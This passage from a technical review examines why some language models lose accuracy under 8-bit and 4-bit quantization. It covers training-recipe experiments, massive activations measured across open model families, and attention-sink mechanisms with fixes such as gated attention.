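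There is no reason to expect rounding to improve a model, so the gains of up to 0.77% give a rough idea of how much the average varies by chance. Most of the losses are no larger than that. Each recipe was run only once, and the tests are small enough for a few questions to matter. On Copa100, which has only 100 questions, the fp16 model with weight decay 0.1 answered three fewer correctly after quantization, and this accounts for nearly three quarters of its 0.76% average loss.

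Only two runs lost more than 1%. Both used weak weight decay, one without clipping and the other in fp16. Fixing either problem was enough to keep the loss below 1%. With weight decay at 0.001, adding clipping turned a loss of 1.36% into a gain of 0.41%. Without clipping, raising the weight decay to 0.1 reduced the loss to 0.09%. The paper recommends strong weight decay in general, but in bf16 with clipping, 0.01 did slightly better than 0.1. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) supports the recommendation for low-bit weights. It found that stronger weight decay reduced the damage from 3- and 4-bit quantization, though the learning rate had a larger effect.

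Dropout of 0.1, the rate used for OPT, made no difference. Higher rates appear to increase the loss from quantization, but only slightly, and a rate of 0.8 damages the model even before quantization, cutting average accuracy in 16 bits from 65.9% to 51.2%. Dropout therefore doesn't explain why BLOOM-7.1B tolerates 8-bit rounding and OPT-6.7B doesn't, and neither do the other three settings.

No recipe that Cohere tried came close to reproducing OPT's failure, which is a further problem for explaining that failure by its training recipe. OPT-6.7B lost about a third of its accuracy, while the worst Cohere variant lost less than 2%. Longer training might have widened the gap between recipes, because the damage increased with the number of steps, and the fp16 model with weak weight decay was already doing badly at 15,000 steps.

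### Why the settings might matter

Weight decay multiplies each weight by slightly less than one at every step. In the usual version of AdamW, the optimiser that Cohere used, this factor is one minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight that receives no other updates halves in about 69,000 steps. With a weight decay of 0.001, it shrinks by less than 1% over the same period. Strong decay therefore shrinks large weights unless updates from the training text keep them large, and smaller weights tend to produce smaller activations. Gradient clipping could prevent large weights from forming by limiting the effect of an unusual batch.

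The number format affects how stable training is. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fraction and an exponent. The exponent has 5 bits in fp16 and 8 in bf16, so fp16 covers a narrower range, and values outside it either become zero or overflow. Ahmadian and colleagues suspect that the loss of very small values in particular makes training less stable. Their fp16 models did not train successfully until they moved the arithmetic of the normalisation layers to 32 bits.

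Other developers had similar trouble. In BigScience's early experiments with a 104-billion-parameter model, training in fp16 broke down irreversibly, and switching to bf16 solved the problem. During the training of OPT-175B, the loss repeatedly shot up. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when this happened, the activations in the last layer tended to grow sharply and loss scaling, which keeps small gradients from vanishing in fp16, tended to fail. This connects unstable training with large activations, but it doesn't show that the instability left permanent outliers in the finished model.

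To look for a mechanism, the Cohere researchers compared the fp16 and bf16 variants with weight decay 0.01. They examined the vectors that the attention blocks turn into queries, keys and values. In block 14, their example, rounding these vectors to 8 bits produced 6.9 times as much error in the fp16 model as in the bf16 model.

Part of the difference may come from the *gains*, the learned factors in the normalisation layer just before the attention block. Unequal gains can make a few dimensions of the vector much larger than the others. The standard deviation of the gains was twice as large in the fp16 model.

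The weights that multiply the vector can make matters worse. The *spectral norm* of a matrix W is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector:

‖W‖₂ = max ‖Wx‖ / ‖x‖

If rounding changes the input by an error e, the output changes by at most ‖W‖₂ × ‖e‖, where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. The fp16 model had four times the spectral norm and a larger rounding error, which together made the upper limit on its output error about 28 times as high. The real difference in damage is probably much smaller, because a matrix with a large spectral norm can also amplify the useful part of the input.

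The OPT model with about 6 billion parameters had 27.7 times the rounding error of Cohere's final model of similar size, but the standard deviation of its activations was only 1.8 times as large. If OPT's activations had just been larger overall, both numbers would have grown by about the same factor. The extra error is consistent with a few extreme values widening the rounding steps for all the others. OPT's spectral norms were also generally higher than those of BLOOM and the Cohere model.

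The gains, however, don't explain OPT's outliers, because every gain in the OPT model equals exactly 1. The researchers found no mention of this choice in Meta's paper or code. Unequal gains may amplify outliers in some models, but BLOOM-7.1B tolerates 8-bit rounding even though its gains vary five times as much as Cohere's.

### Position encoding and other explanations for BLOOM

ALiBi is another possible reason for BLOOM's robustness. *Benford's Law as a Distributional Prior for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) tested *smoothing*, which divides large activation dimensions by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant. This leaves their product unchanged but makes the activations easier to round and the weights harder. Smoothing helped Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models but lowered BLOOM-1.1B's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of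 a passage, from 38.4% to 37.5%. The paper suggests that ALiBi, together with normalisation before each block, may already keep BLOOM's activations easy to round.

Ahmadian and colleagues describe both BLOOM and OPT as normalising before each block, so that can't be what distinguishes the two families. They also trained models with ALiBi, with learned position vectors and with fixed ones, and the losses in 8 bits were within 0.06% of one another. But all three models used the most favourable recipe, so there was hardly any damage for ALiBi to prevent. ALiBi might still help a model trained in fp16 with weak weight decay.

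BLOOM also has this problem to some degree. BLOOM-176B loses four points under plain quantization, but Xiao and colleagues found that with smoothing it scored 68.3% in 8 bits, about the same as in 16 bits. This suggests that large activations cause most of the loss.

### Looking for the outlier features

With help from Dettmers, Ahmadian and colleagues tried to count the outlier features in their own models. They passed 20 random samples of C4 text through each model and counted a dimension only if it met the definition in every sample. At the original threshold of 6, they found none in any of the 6-billion-parameter variants or the four final models.

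They then lowered the threshold to 4.2, the point at which exactly one dimension qualified in the final 410-million-parameter model. They also tried a rule without a fixed threshold, counting a value as large if it was more than four standard deviations above its token's mean. The table shows the results for some of the models alongside the change in accuracy.

| Model | Change in 8 bits | Outliers, threshold 4.2 | Outliers, four standard deviations |
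|---|---|---|---|
| 6B, fp16, weight decay 0.01 | −1.73% | 6 | 8 |
| 6B, bf16, weight decay 0.001, no clipping | −1.36% | 0 | 2 |
| 6B, fp16, weight decay 0.1 | −0.76% | 0 | 2 |
| 6B, bf16, weight decay 0.1 | +0.32% | 0 | 2 |
| 6B, bf16, weight decay 0.01 | +0.77% | 0 | 0 |
| 6B, final model | −0.49 points | 0 | 7 |
| 410M, final model | −0.51 points | 1 | 55 |

The researchers conclude that the outlier counts have no clear relationship with quantization loss, and the table mostly supports this. The model that lost 1.36% has no more outliers than one that lost nothing. The final 410-million-parameter model has 55 outliers by the relative rule, yet it loses about as much as the final 6-billion-parameter model, which has seven.

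But the variant with the largest loss is the only 6-billion-parameter model with any outliers at the threshold of 4.2. They affect about two thirds of its layers and token positions, a share of layers similar to GPT-J's in the 2022 table. Outliers may therefore have contributed to the worst loss, even though the number of outliers does not predict how the other models rank by loss. The count also does not measure how large the outliers are.

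The larger of the two final models has fewer outliers under the relative rule, which is the opposite of the trend in LLM.int8(). This comparison covers only two models because Ahmadian and colleagues don't list the adjusted counts for the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The result at the original threshold covers all four sizes.

### The final models in 8 and 4 bits

The final models used bf16, weight decay of 0.1, gradient clipping at 1.0 and no dropout. BigScience had used the same four settings for BLOOM-176B. The table gives the four models' average accuracy across the eight tests in 16 bits, with 8-bit weights and activations, and with 4-bit weights only.

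| Parameters | 16 bits | W8A8 | Change | 4-bit weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 59.36% | 58.85% | −0.5 points | 55.93% | −3.4 points |
| 6B | 72.67% | 72.18% | −0.5 points | 66.74% | −5.9 points |
| 13B | 72.83% | 72.59% | −0.2 points | 65.92% | −6.9 points |
| 52B | 77.31% | 77.39% | +0.1 points | 73.72% | −3.6 points |

In 8 bits, the loss shrinks as the models grow. The differences are too small to establish a trend in that direction, and one additional correct answer on Copa100 explains the whole gain at 52 billion parameters. But there is no sign of the collapse seen in OPT. For OPT-66B, the closest OPT model in size, the Cohere researchers cite a drop of about 42% on three of the tests, where their own model's average hardly changed. (The paper's introduction gives a loss of about 0.25% for the 52-billion-parameter model, which doesn't match its table of results.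 Either number is negligible next to OPT's.)

With 4-bit weights, the accuracy lost to quantization increases as models grow from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, then nearly halves at 52 billion. The results up to 13 billion alone would suggest that larger models are harder to quantize. As a share of each model's original accuracy, the losses follow the same pattern, at 5.8%, 8.2%, 9.5% and 4.6% from the smallest model to the largest. The paper describes the loss of 3.6 at 52 billion parameters as relative, but it is in percentage points.

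The recipe seems to protect weights less reliably than activations. On LAMBADA, the paper compares a drop of 8.6 for its largest model with drops of 29.5% for BLOOM-176B and 18.7% for BLOOM-7B. But Cohere's 13-billion-parameter model dropped 24.8 points on the same test, which is worse than BLOOM-7B in both points and percentages.

BLOOM and GLM-130B show even more clearly that a model can tolerate quantization of its weights but not its activations, or the reverse. GLM-130B fails with plain 8-bit activations, and its developers report that about 30% of its activation dimensions are outliers. Yet 4-bit weights lowered its LAMBADA accuracy only from 80.2% to 79.5%. BLOOM tolerates 8-bit activations but loses more accuracy with 4-bit weights. According to *GLM-130B*, two of BLOOM's weight matrices, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block, have more widely spread values,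 so 4-bit rounding needs larger steps there.

### How far the 52-billion-parameter result reaches

BLOOM-176B had already shown that size alone doesn't make plain 8-bit quantization fail. Cohere's final model shows that size alone doesn't produce outlier features either, as LLM.int8() defines them. One counterexample is enough to establish this, even though there was only one run and many of the differences between recipes in the smaller comparisons were within the range of chance.

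Comparing OPT with the Cohere models can't show what went wrong in OPT, because the models differ in much more than the four settings. Meta trained OPT on different text, used a different non-linear function, and changed the learning rate several times during the run. Cohere's data show that its recipe is sufficient to avoid the failure, but not which parts of it are necessary.

Larger models could also still be more vulnerable to a bad training recipe. The researchers abandoned their first comparison because 410-million-parameter models lost so little performance when quantized, and they saw losses above 1% only after moving to 6 billion parameters. They then trained the larger models with only the most favourable recipe. If the fp16 recipe with weak weight decay had lost 1.7% at 6 billion parameters and 30% at 52 billion, these experiments would not have detected the difference.

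## The largest activations in 24 open models (2026)

LLM.int8() and the Cohere study mainly counted the dimensions that contain outliers. Later researchers measured the magnitude of the largest single values, which could also grow with model size.

### Massive activations in the Llama 2 models

Sun and colleagues (2024) found massive activations (values above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median) in a wide range of models, but the largest value did not rise steadily with model size. It was 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, 1,264 in LLaMA2-13B and more than 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B.

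Whether outliers grow with model size can depend on the measure. Between the first two models, which have 7 and 13 billion parameters, the largest activation halved, but the number of outlier features rose from 10 to 25, using nearly the same definition as in LLM.int8().

Massive activations vary little from text to text. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-13B averaged 1,278 in magnitude, with a standard deviation of 15. The model depends on these values. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero in the layer where they first appear, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729, but replacing them with their averages left perplexity at 4.88.

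Some models depend less on their massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on more model families in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* and found that OPT-6.7B kept its perplexity of 10.99 without its massive activations. Yet plain 8-bit quantization lowers this model's accuracy by 22 points, so a model that doesn't need its massive activations can still lose a lot of accuracy in 8 bits.

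### One measuring procedure

Chen and colleagues measured the largest activation in 24 models from eight families, most of them released after the models in the 2024 study. The families are Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL (a version that also processes images), Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, the Chinese Ling series, and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Every model processed the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, including web pages, code, mathematics and Chinese text. The researchers recorded the residual stream after each layer, the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, and three other kinds of activation. They then took the largest magnitude anywhere in each model.

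A maximum can depend on a single unusual text, so the measurement was repeated on random subsets of the texts for four of the models. With 1,000 texts, the standard deviation across five subsets was at most 10.1% of the average. The choice of texts could therefore explain a difference of a few per cent between models, but not a severalfold one.

Massive activations are still common. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, call them pervasive, and Chen and colleagues report that 20 of their 24 models have at least one. (Two of the 20 are doubtful. The peaks listed for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5-27B are only about 59 and 742 times the median at their tokens.)

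### Size within a family

The table shows the largest activation in each model, leaving out mixture-of-experts models, which have a different design. "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7,968 (1.5B) | 13,248 (7B) | 30,848 (32B) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,248 (3B) | 8,256 (7B) | 22,144 (32B) |
| Qwen3 | 14,208 (1.7B) | 17,664 (8B) | 35,328 (32B) |
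| Qwen3.5 | 122 (0.8B) | 956 (9B) | about 1,850 (27B) |
| Gemma 2 | at least 2,992 (2B) | at least 1,656 (9B) | at least 157,696 (27B) |
| Gemma 3 | 245,760 (4B) | | 696,320 (27B) |

For Gemma 2, Chen and colleagues give exact figures for only one representative layer per model, so the true maxima may be higher. They confirm that the maximum across all layers is lower in the 9-billion-parameter model than in the 2-billion-parameter one.

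In the other five families, the maximum rises with every step in size, but more slowly than the number of parameters. If the trend within each family followed a power law, a model with ten times as many parameters would have a maximum about twice as large in Qwen3, between six and seven times as large in Qwen2.5-VL, and somewhere in between in the other three families.

This is the best support in recent models for the claim that outliers grow with size, at least when measured by the largest value. But each family contributes only two or three models, and nobody outside the companies can check whether those models differ only in size. The dip in Gemma 2, followed by a jump of up to two orders of magnitude, suggests that other differences within a family can matter more than size.

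### Families and generations

The largest activation varies much more between model families than within them. At 27 billion parameters, the maximum in Gemma 3 is more than 370 times that in Qwen3.5. When mixture-of-experts models are included, the highest maximum at roughly this size is 5,000 times the lowest. The smallest Gemma 3 model has an eighth of the parameters of Qwen2.5-32B, but its maximum is eight times as large.

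The Gemma 3 models in the survey had been trained further to follow instructions, while most of the others had not. This difference probably explains little of the gap. Chen and colleagues compared three Qwen2.5 models with their instruction-tuned versions. With tuning, the largest activation stayed the same at 1.5 billion parameters, rose by 0.5% at 7 billion, and fell from 30,848 to 22,144 at 32 billion.

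Owen and colleagues also encountered large activations in Gemma 3, and had to run these models in 32 bits because the values exceeded fp16's limit of about 65,500.

In all three size groups of Alibaba's models, the maximum activation rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply in Qwen3.5. Among the largest dense models, it went from 30,848 to 35,328 to about 1,850. Even the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, has a maximum more than seven times that of Qwen3.5-27B. By contrast, Google's newer Gemma 3 models have higher maxima than its Gemma 2 models.

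Parameter count alone therefore cannot predict a model's largest activation even to within a factor of 100. Chen and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational and do not identify which design or training choices cause the differences.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has layers with many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its weights for every token. In the name Qwen3-30B-A3B, "30B" means 30 billion total parameters and "A3B" means 3 billion are active for each token.

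| Mixture-of-experts model | Maximum | Dense model | Maximum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | Qwen3.5-27B | about 1,850 | 14.0 |

Chen and colleagues think the smaller number of active parameters is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The Qwen3 pair supports this view, because the dense Qwen3-1.7B has fewer active parameters than the mixture-of-experts model but a maximum nine times as high. The evidence from Qwen3.5 is weaker. The maximum is 122 in the dense model with 0.8 billion parameters and 956 in the one with 9 billion. A dense model with 3 billion parameters would presumably fall between these values, and might not be far above the mixture-of-experts model's 132.

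Both pairs come from Alibaba, and two mixture-of-experts models from other developers don't fit the pattern. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has a maximum of at least 43,008, higher than any Qwen model in the survey. In the 2024 study, Mixtral-8x7B reached 7,100, compared with 2,622 for LLaMA2-7B. The mixture-of-experts design may have lowered the maximum in Alibaba's models, but models with that design can still have large maximums.

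### Longer training

The Ling developers released copies of their Ling-mini model from several points in training, so their activations can be compared at a fixed model size. The largest activation was 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens, 9,024 after 10 trillion, 9,600 after 15 trillion and 10,240 after 20 trillion, an overall increase by a factor of 1.34. The last two increases, of 6 to 7% each, are small enough that they may depend on the choice of texts.

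*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports the opposite result from training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch. Doubling the training text from 100 to 200 billion tokens lowered the maximum from 3,818 to 1,848, although the model's predictions improved. These runs were far shorter than Ling-mini's, and the longer run did not continue the shorter one, so both results may be right. Together they don't show that more training generally raises the maximum.

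In the same experiments, changing the training settings changed the maximum even though the architecture and size stayed fixed. Removing weight decay raised it from 3,818 to 12,275, and using a quarter of the usual learning rate lowered it to 1,447. The highest value is more than eight times the lowest, whereas the maximum in Qwen2.5 less than quadruples from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A modest difference in training settings between two models of different sizes could therefore be mistaken for an effect of size.

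### An 8-bit reconstruction test

Chen and colleagues tested whether a large maximum leads to large rounding errors by quantizing activations from eight of the models to 8 bits. For each model, they took the residual stream at the layer with the highest peak and used a single scale for all tokens and dimensions. They set the scale with 128 texts and measured the error on 256 others.

Their measure is the signal-to-quantization-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

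SQNR = 10 × log₁₀(sum of squared activations / sum of squared errors)

Higher values are better. At 10 dB, the squared errors add up to a tenth of the squared activations, and at 20 dB they add up to a hundredth.

The researchers tried setting the scale with ordinary absmax and with clipping. Clipping calculated the scale without the largest 0.1% of magnitudes, then reduced those magnitudes to the limit.

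| Models | Absmax | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 29.1 dB | 26.3 dB |
| Most models with medium or high maxima | about 10 to 14 dB | about 0.2 to 0.4 dB |

The model with the lowest maximum activation did best under both methods. Two other Qwen3.5 models, the 9B and the 35B-A3B, also had low maxima but scored substantially lower, so the rest of the distribution matters too.

In the bottom row, a ratio of 0.2 to 0.4 dB means that clipping loses 91 to 95% of the sum of squares, so a tiny fraction of the activations must account for nearly all of it. The ordinary values make up the remaining 5 to 9%. Under absmax, the error is 4 to 10% of the total, about what one would expect if absmax rounded nearly all the ordinary values to zero.

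Qwen3-8B shows why this can happen. Its maximum of 17,664 makes each 8-bit step 139 wide, so every value below about 70 rounds to zero. In the representative layer, 99% of the values are about 4 or less.

The test confirms that a huge value ruins the precision of every value that shares its scale. But SQNR is a poor guide to how much quantization would harm a model's performance, because it gives most weight to the largest values. The earlier example of 0.5, −1.2, 0.8 and 60 has an SQNR of about 32 dB in 4 bits, higher than that of any model in the test, even though three of the four values become zero. Chen and colleagues did not run any of the models in 8 bits to measure perplexity or accuracy, and they present the test only as a quick check.

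### From the residual stream to the quantized multiplication

The largest activation in a model doesn't indicate how many dimensions or tokens have large values. Chen and colleagues did not count outlier features, so their survey can't show whether outliers spread to more dimensions as these families grow. The count can rise while the maximum falls, as earlier measurements of LLaMA2-7B and 13B showed.

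The location of the maximum matters too. In 22 of the 24 models, it lies in the residual stream, but W8A8 and W4A4 usually round the inputs to the matrix multiplications, most of which come directly after a normalisation layer. For a vector h with d dimensions, RMSNorm without its learned factors computes

normalised value = √d × hᵢ / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. No entry can be larger than ‖h‖, so, as Sun and colleagues point out in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, no normalised value can exceed √d. The limit is 64 for the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA2-7B and about 91 for the 8,192 dimensions of LLaMA3-70B, however large the values in the stream become.

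In LLaMA2-13B, with 5,120 dimensions, both massive activations occur at the first token, with magnitudes of 1,264 and 781. They account for almost all of the vector's length of about 1,486, and normalisation reduces them to roughly 61 and 38. If both were ten times as large, the normalised values would be almost the same. Beyond a certain point, a larger maximum in the residual stream therefore adds almost nothing to the rounding error in the next multiplication.

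A normalised value of 61 can still increase quantization error. If the whole matrix shares one 8-bit scale, this value makes the step 0.48 wide, which is coarse for the other tokens, whose normalised values typically have magnitudes around 1. If each token has its own scale, only the first token has this wide step. Normalisation has already brought most of that token's other values close to zero, reducing an entry of 0.4 to about 0.02.

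The limit of √d applies before the learned factors, or gains, multiply each dimension. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, examined the two steps of normalization separately in LLaMA-13B. After removing the massive activations, they found that dividing by the vector's overall size created no additional outlier dimensions, but multiplying by the gains did. Outliers that are not visible in the residual stream can therefore still make a model harder to quantize.

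In the Llama design, the last matrix multiplication in each feed-forward block has no normalisation layer directly before it. The block expands its input into two longer vectors, applies a non-linear function to one, multiplies them entry by entry and passes the product to its last matrix. In the second layer of LLaMA-3.2-3B, Raman and colleagues found that the largest magnitude after normalisation was 4.2. The largest magnitudes in the two longer vectors were 36.5 and 13.7. In the product vector, the largest was 499 and the next largest was 37.

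With one 8-bit scale for that token, the value of 499 makes each step 3.9 wide, compared with 0.29 if the largest value were 37. Chen and colleagues recorded one of the two expanded vectors before the non-linear function, and the block's output, but not the product. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the same multiplication produced a value of 328 that entered the residual stream, so large values in the two places can be connected. But the output also depends on the weights of the last matrix, so a model's maximum in the stream doesn't determine how large the input to this multiplication was.

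## Experiments that remove outliers by changing the model or its training

To find what causes outliers, researchers have trained pairs of models that differ in one component and checked whether the outliers disappear. This is more direct than comparing finished models, which differ in too many ways for the comparison to identify a cause. Researchers have tested attention, normalisation, the optimiser and the residual connections this way, and several changes remove most of the outliers without making the model's predictions worse.

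### Attention heads with nothing to add

An attention block contains several *heads*, each with its own queries, keys and values. To process a token, a head compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it can see, which gives a score for each of them. The softmax function turns the scores into shares of attention:

share of token i = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

The head then adds up the tokens' values, weighted by their shares. The shares are always positive and sum to 1, so a head cannot directly output zero, even when nothing in the rest of the text is useful for a token.

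In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) argued that outliers arise because models learn to work around this limit. Their account has four steps.

1. To add almost nothing, a head gives nearly all its attention to an uninformative token whose value vector is close to zero, such as a full stop. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*.
2. The sink's score must be far above the others. If 1,000 other tokens have a score of 0, the sink needs 11.5 to receive 99% of the attention and 13.8 to receive 99.9%. No finite score gives it 100%.
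3. The head computes its scores from normalised vectors, and normalisation shrinks large values. An earlier feed-forward block must therefore produce an extremely large value at the sink token to create a big enough gap.
4. Since the other shares never reach exactly zero, training keeps pushing the scores apart, and the outliers keep growing.

BERT-base fits this account. Bondarenko and colleagues looked for outliers, defined as values more than six standard deviations from the mean, in the feed-forward outputs of two late layers. The outliers appeared in only seven of the 768 dimensions, and over 97% occurred at separators, full stops and commas. The attention head corresponding to one of the most affected dimensions gave almost all its attention to the same tokens, whose value vectors were small. In an image model, the same pattern appeared at background patches.

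In Llama and Qwen models, the sink is usually the first token. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, this is because a token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. Attention then multiplies that token's representation by a fixed matrix, whatever the text. In seven models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so in later positions.

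An early feed-forward block then amplifies the result. In the affected dimensions of LLaMA2-7B, the block's output is roughly λ(s·h)², where h is the token's normalised vector, s is a direction that these dimensions nearly share, and λ is a very large factor. A token whose vector points along s therefore gets massive activations in all of these dimensions. After the next normalisation, those few entries dominate the vector, so different sink tokens have almost the same key. An attention head can learn queries that give this key a high score in any text.

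### Clipped softmax and gated attention

If heads need outliers because they can't output zero, letting them output zero should remove the outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two ways. *Clipped softmax* stretches the shares slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

share = clip((ζ − γ) × softmax + γ, 0, 1)

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, every share below about 2.9% becomes exactly zero. Clipped shares also produce no training signal, so training doesn't use them to push the scores further apart. *Gated attention* keeps the softmax unchanged and multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which a small added network computes from the token's vector. When this number is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to.

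They trained language models from scratch on books and Wikipedia, then quantized weights and activations to 8 bits. The last two columns of the table give perplexity. BERT predicts hidden words rather than the next word, so its perplexity isn't comparable with OPT's. Kurtosis here is calculated over individual activations, not whole dimensions.

| Model | Attention | Largest activation | Kurtosis | 16 bits | 8 bits |
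|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 109M | Standard | 735 | 3,076 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| | Clipped softmax | 21.5 | 80 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| | Gated | 39.2 | 201 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT, 125M | Standard | 340 | 1,778 | 15.84 | 21.18 |
| | Clipped softmax | 63.2 | 19,728 | 16.29 | 37.20 |
| | Gated | 8.7 | 18.9 | 15.55 | 16.02 |
| OPT, 350M | Standard | 253 | 2,689 | 13.19 | 37.52 |
| | Gated | 65.4 | 261 | 13.01 | 14.42 |
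| OPT, 1.3B | Standard | 428 | 2,756 | 12.13 | 989.6 |
| | Gated | 67.2 | 444 | 12.21 | 29.95 |

In BERT, both changes remove nearly all of the quantization loss without hurting 16-bit performance. In OPT, clipped softmax lowers the largest activation but raises kurtosis tenfold and makes quantization worse. Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain this. Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, later modified clipped softmax so that it also works for models that predict the next word.

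Gating accounts for only part of the improvement in OPT-125M. The gated model in the table also had weight decay on its normalisation gains, and the standard one did not. Adding this decay to the standard model cut its largest activation from 340 to 88 but raised its 8-bit perplexity to 39.46, so a smaller maximum again came with a larger loss. The gated model still did well without the decay, at 16.25. The confounding matters more for the image model. Its 8-bit accuracy rose from 69.2% to 79.8% with gating and an extra normalisation layer, but the extra layer alone raised it to 79.6%.

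The OPT models were trained similarly, so their results can also be compared across sizes. Quantization multiplies the perplexity of the standard models by 1.3 at 125 million parameters, 2.8 at 350 million and 82 at 1.3 billion. With gating, the factors are 1.03, 1.11 and 2.45. In both series, perplexity rose by a larger factor in larger models. The outlier measures explain this poorly, since kurtosis in the standard models hardly changes between 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the largest activation less than doubles. With only three sizes, the trend is suggestive at best, but it persists after gating has removed most of the outliers.

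### Gates as scaling factors, up to 15 billion parameters

A sink can scale a head's output as well as switch the head on and off. If the sink takes 90% of the attention and has a value of zero, the head's output is a tenth of what the other tokens alone would give. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the outliers serve to produce this scaling. They trained five versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on about 2 billion tokens each.

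Adding a fixed learned vector to the attention output did not prevent outliers, nor did adding a vector whose strength depended on the context. Outliers disappeared when the model had either an artificial sink, made of an extra learned key and value inside the softmax, or the ability to multiply the attention output by a factor that depended on the context. Both changes let the model scale down the real tokens' contribution to a head's output.

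In 16 bits, the version with the scaling factor had a perplexity of 26.95, against 27.24 for the standard model. Rounding the weights to 8 bits raised its perplexity to 29.22 and the standard model's to 93.44. Activation outliers can't have caused these increases directly, because An and colleagues rounded only the weights. In LLaMA2-7B, however, they found extremely large weights in the same feed-forward layers that create and cancel the massive activations. If GPT-2 has similar weights, the scaling factor probably helped by making them unnecessary.

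Alibaba's Qwen team tested gates at a much larger scale in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They trained dense models with 1.7 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion, on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Gating reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. In the 15-billion-parameter model, trained on 400 billion tokens, it lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised the MMLU score from 58.8% to 60.8%. A version with a single gate value per head added only 1.6 million parameters and did almost as well, with a perplexity of 5.79.

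Gating also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model without gates failed to train, while the gated version reached a lower perplexity than it did at the normal rate. Removing attention sinks this way thus improves ordinary performance and adds less than 2% to running time.

### Massive activations without sinks, and sinks without massive activations

According to the do-nothing account, attention sinks require massive activations. Sun and colleagues tested this by changing one setting at a time in a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The "sink ratio" in the table measures how common sinks are.

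| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| One gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalising the attention input only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

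The gate removes both phenomena, as the account predicts, but only if it depends on the current token's vector. A fixed gate for each head left the maximum at 1,884. The next three changes remove most or all of the massive activations but leave the sinks. An extra normalisation layer limits how much a block can add to the residual stream. Dynamic Tanh squashes each entry separately, so one huge entry can no longer shrink the rest. In both cases, the model forms sinks by a different mechanism.

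The last row shows the reverse. Sinks became much rarer when the model never had to predict from short contexts, but the largest activation grew tenfold. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text, and that massive activations are a by-product of normalising only the input to each block. Step 3 of the do-nothing account therefore describes how standard models make sinks, but there are other ways to make them. These results are at full precision, so they don't show how much the changes help quantization.

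### Outliers as a way to rescale other values

Sink tokens don't obviously explain the outlier features described in LLM.int8(), which affect most tokens. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls these dimensions "residual sinks" and reports them even in models without attention sinks. Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, shows no prominent massive activations, and the largest value in its residual stream is only 38.5, but one dimension is still consistently larger than all the others across tokens.

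Qiu's team also reports that massive activations disappear in OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has a learned artificial sink. This conflicts with the maximum of at least 43,008 that Chen and colleagues recorded in gpt-oss-20b, possibly because Qiu's team averaged activations over layers for its comparison, which can hide a peak in a single layer.

They propose that a residual sink lets the model rescale all the other entries in a vector by changing one, because RMSNorm makes the others smaller when one entry is large. For example, if a vector has 4,096 entries and all but one have magnitude 1, normalisation reduces those entries to 0.71 when the exception is 64 and to 0.45 when it is 128.

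The learned gains support this idea. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, most gains are close to 1, but the gain for the residual sink's dimension falls as low as 0.004. The large entry shrinks the others during normalisation, and its gain then reduces it almost to zero before the next matrix multiplication, so its own value evidently matters little to the next block.

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens.

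| Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clip the residual stream at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clip the residual stream at 100 | training failed | |
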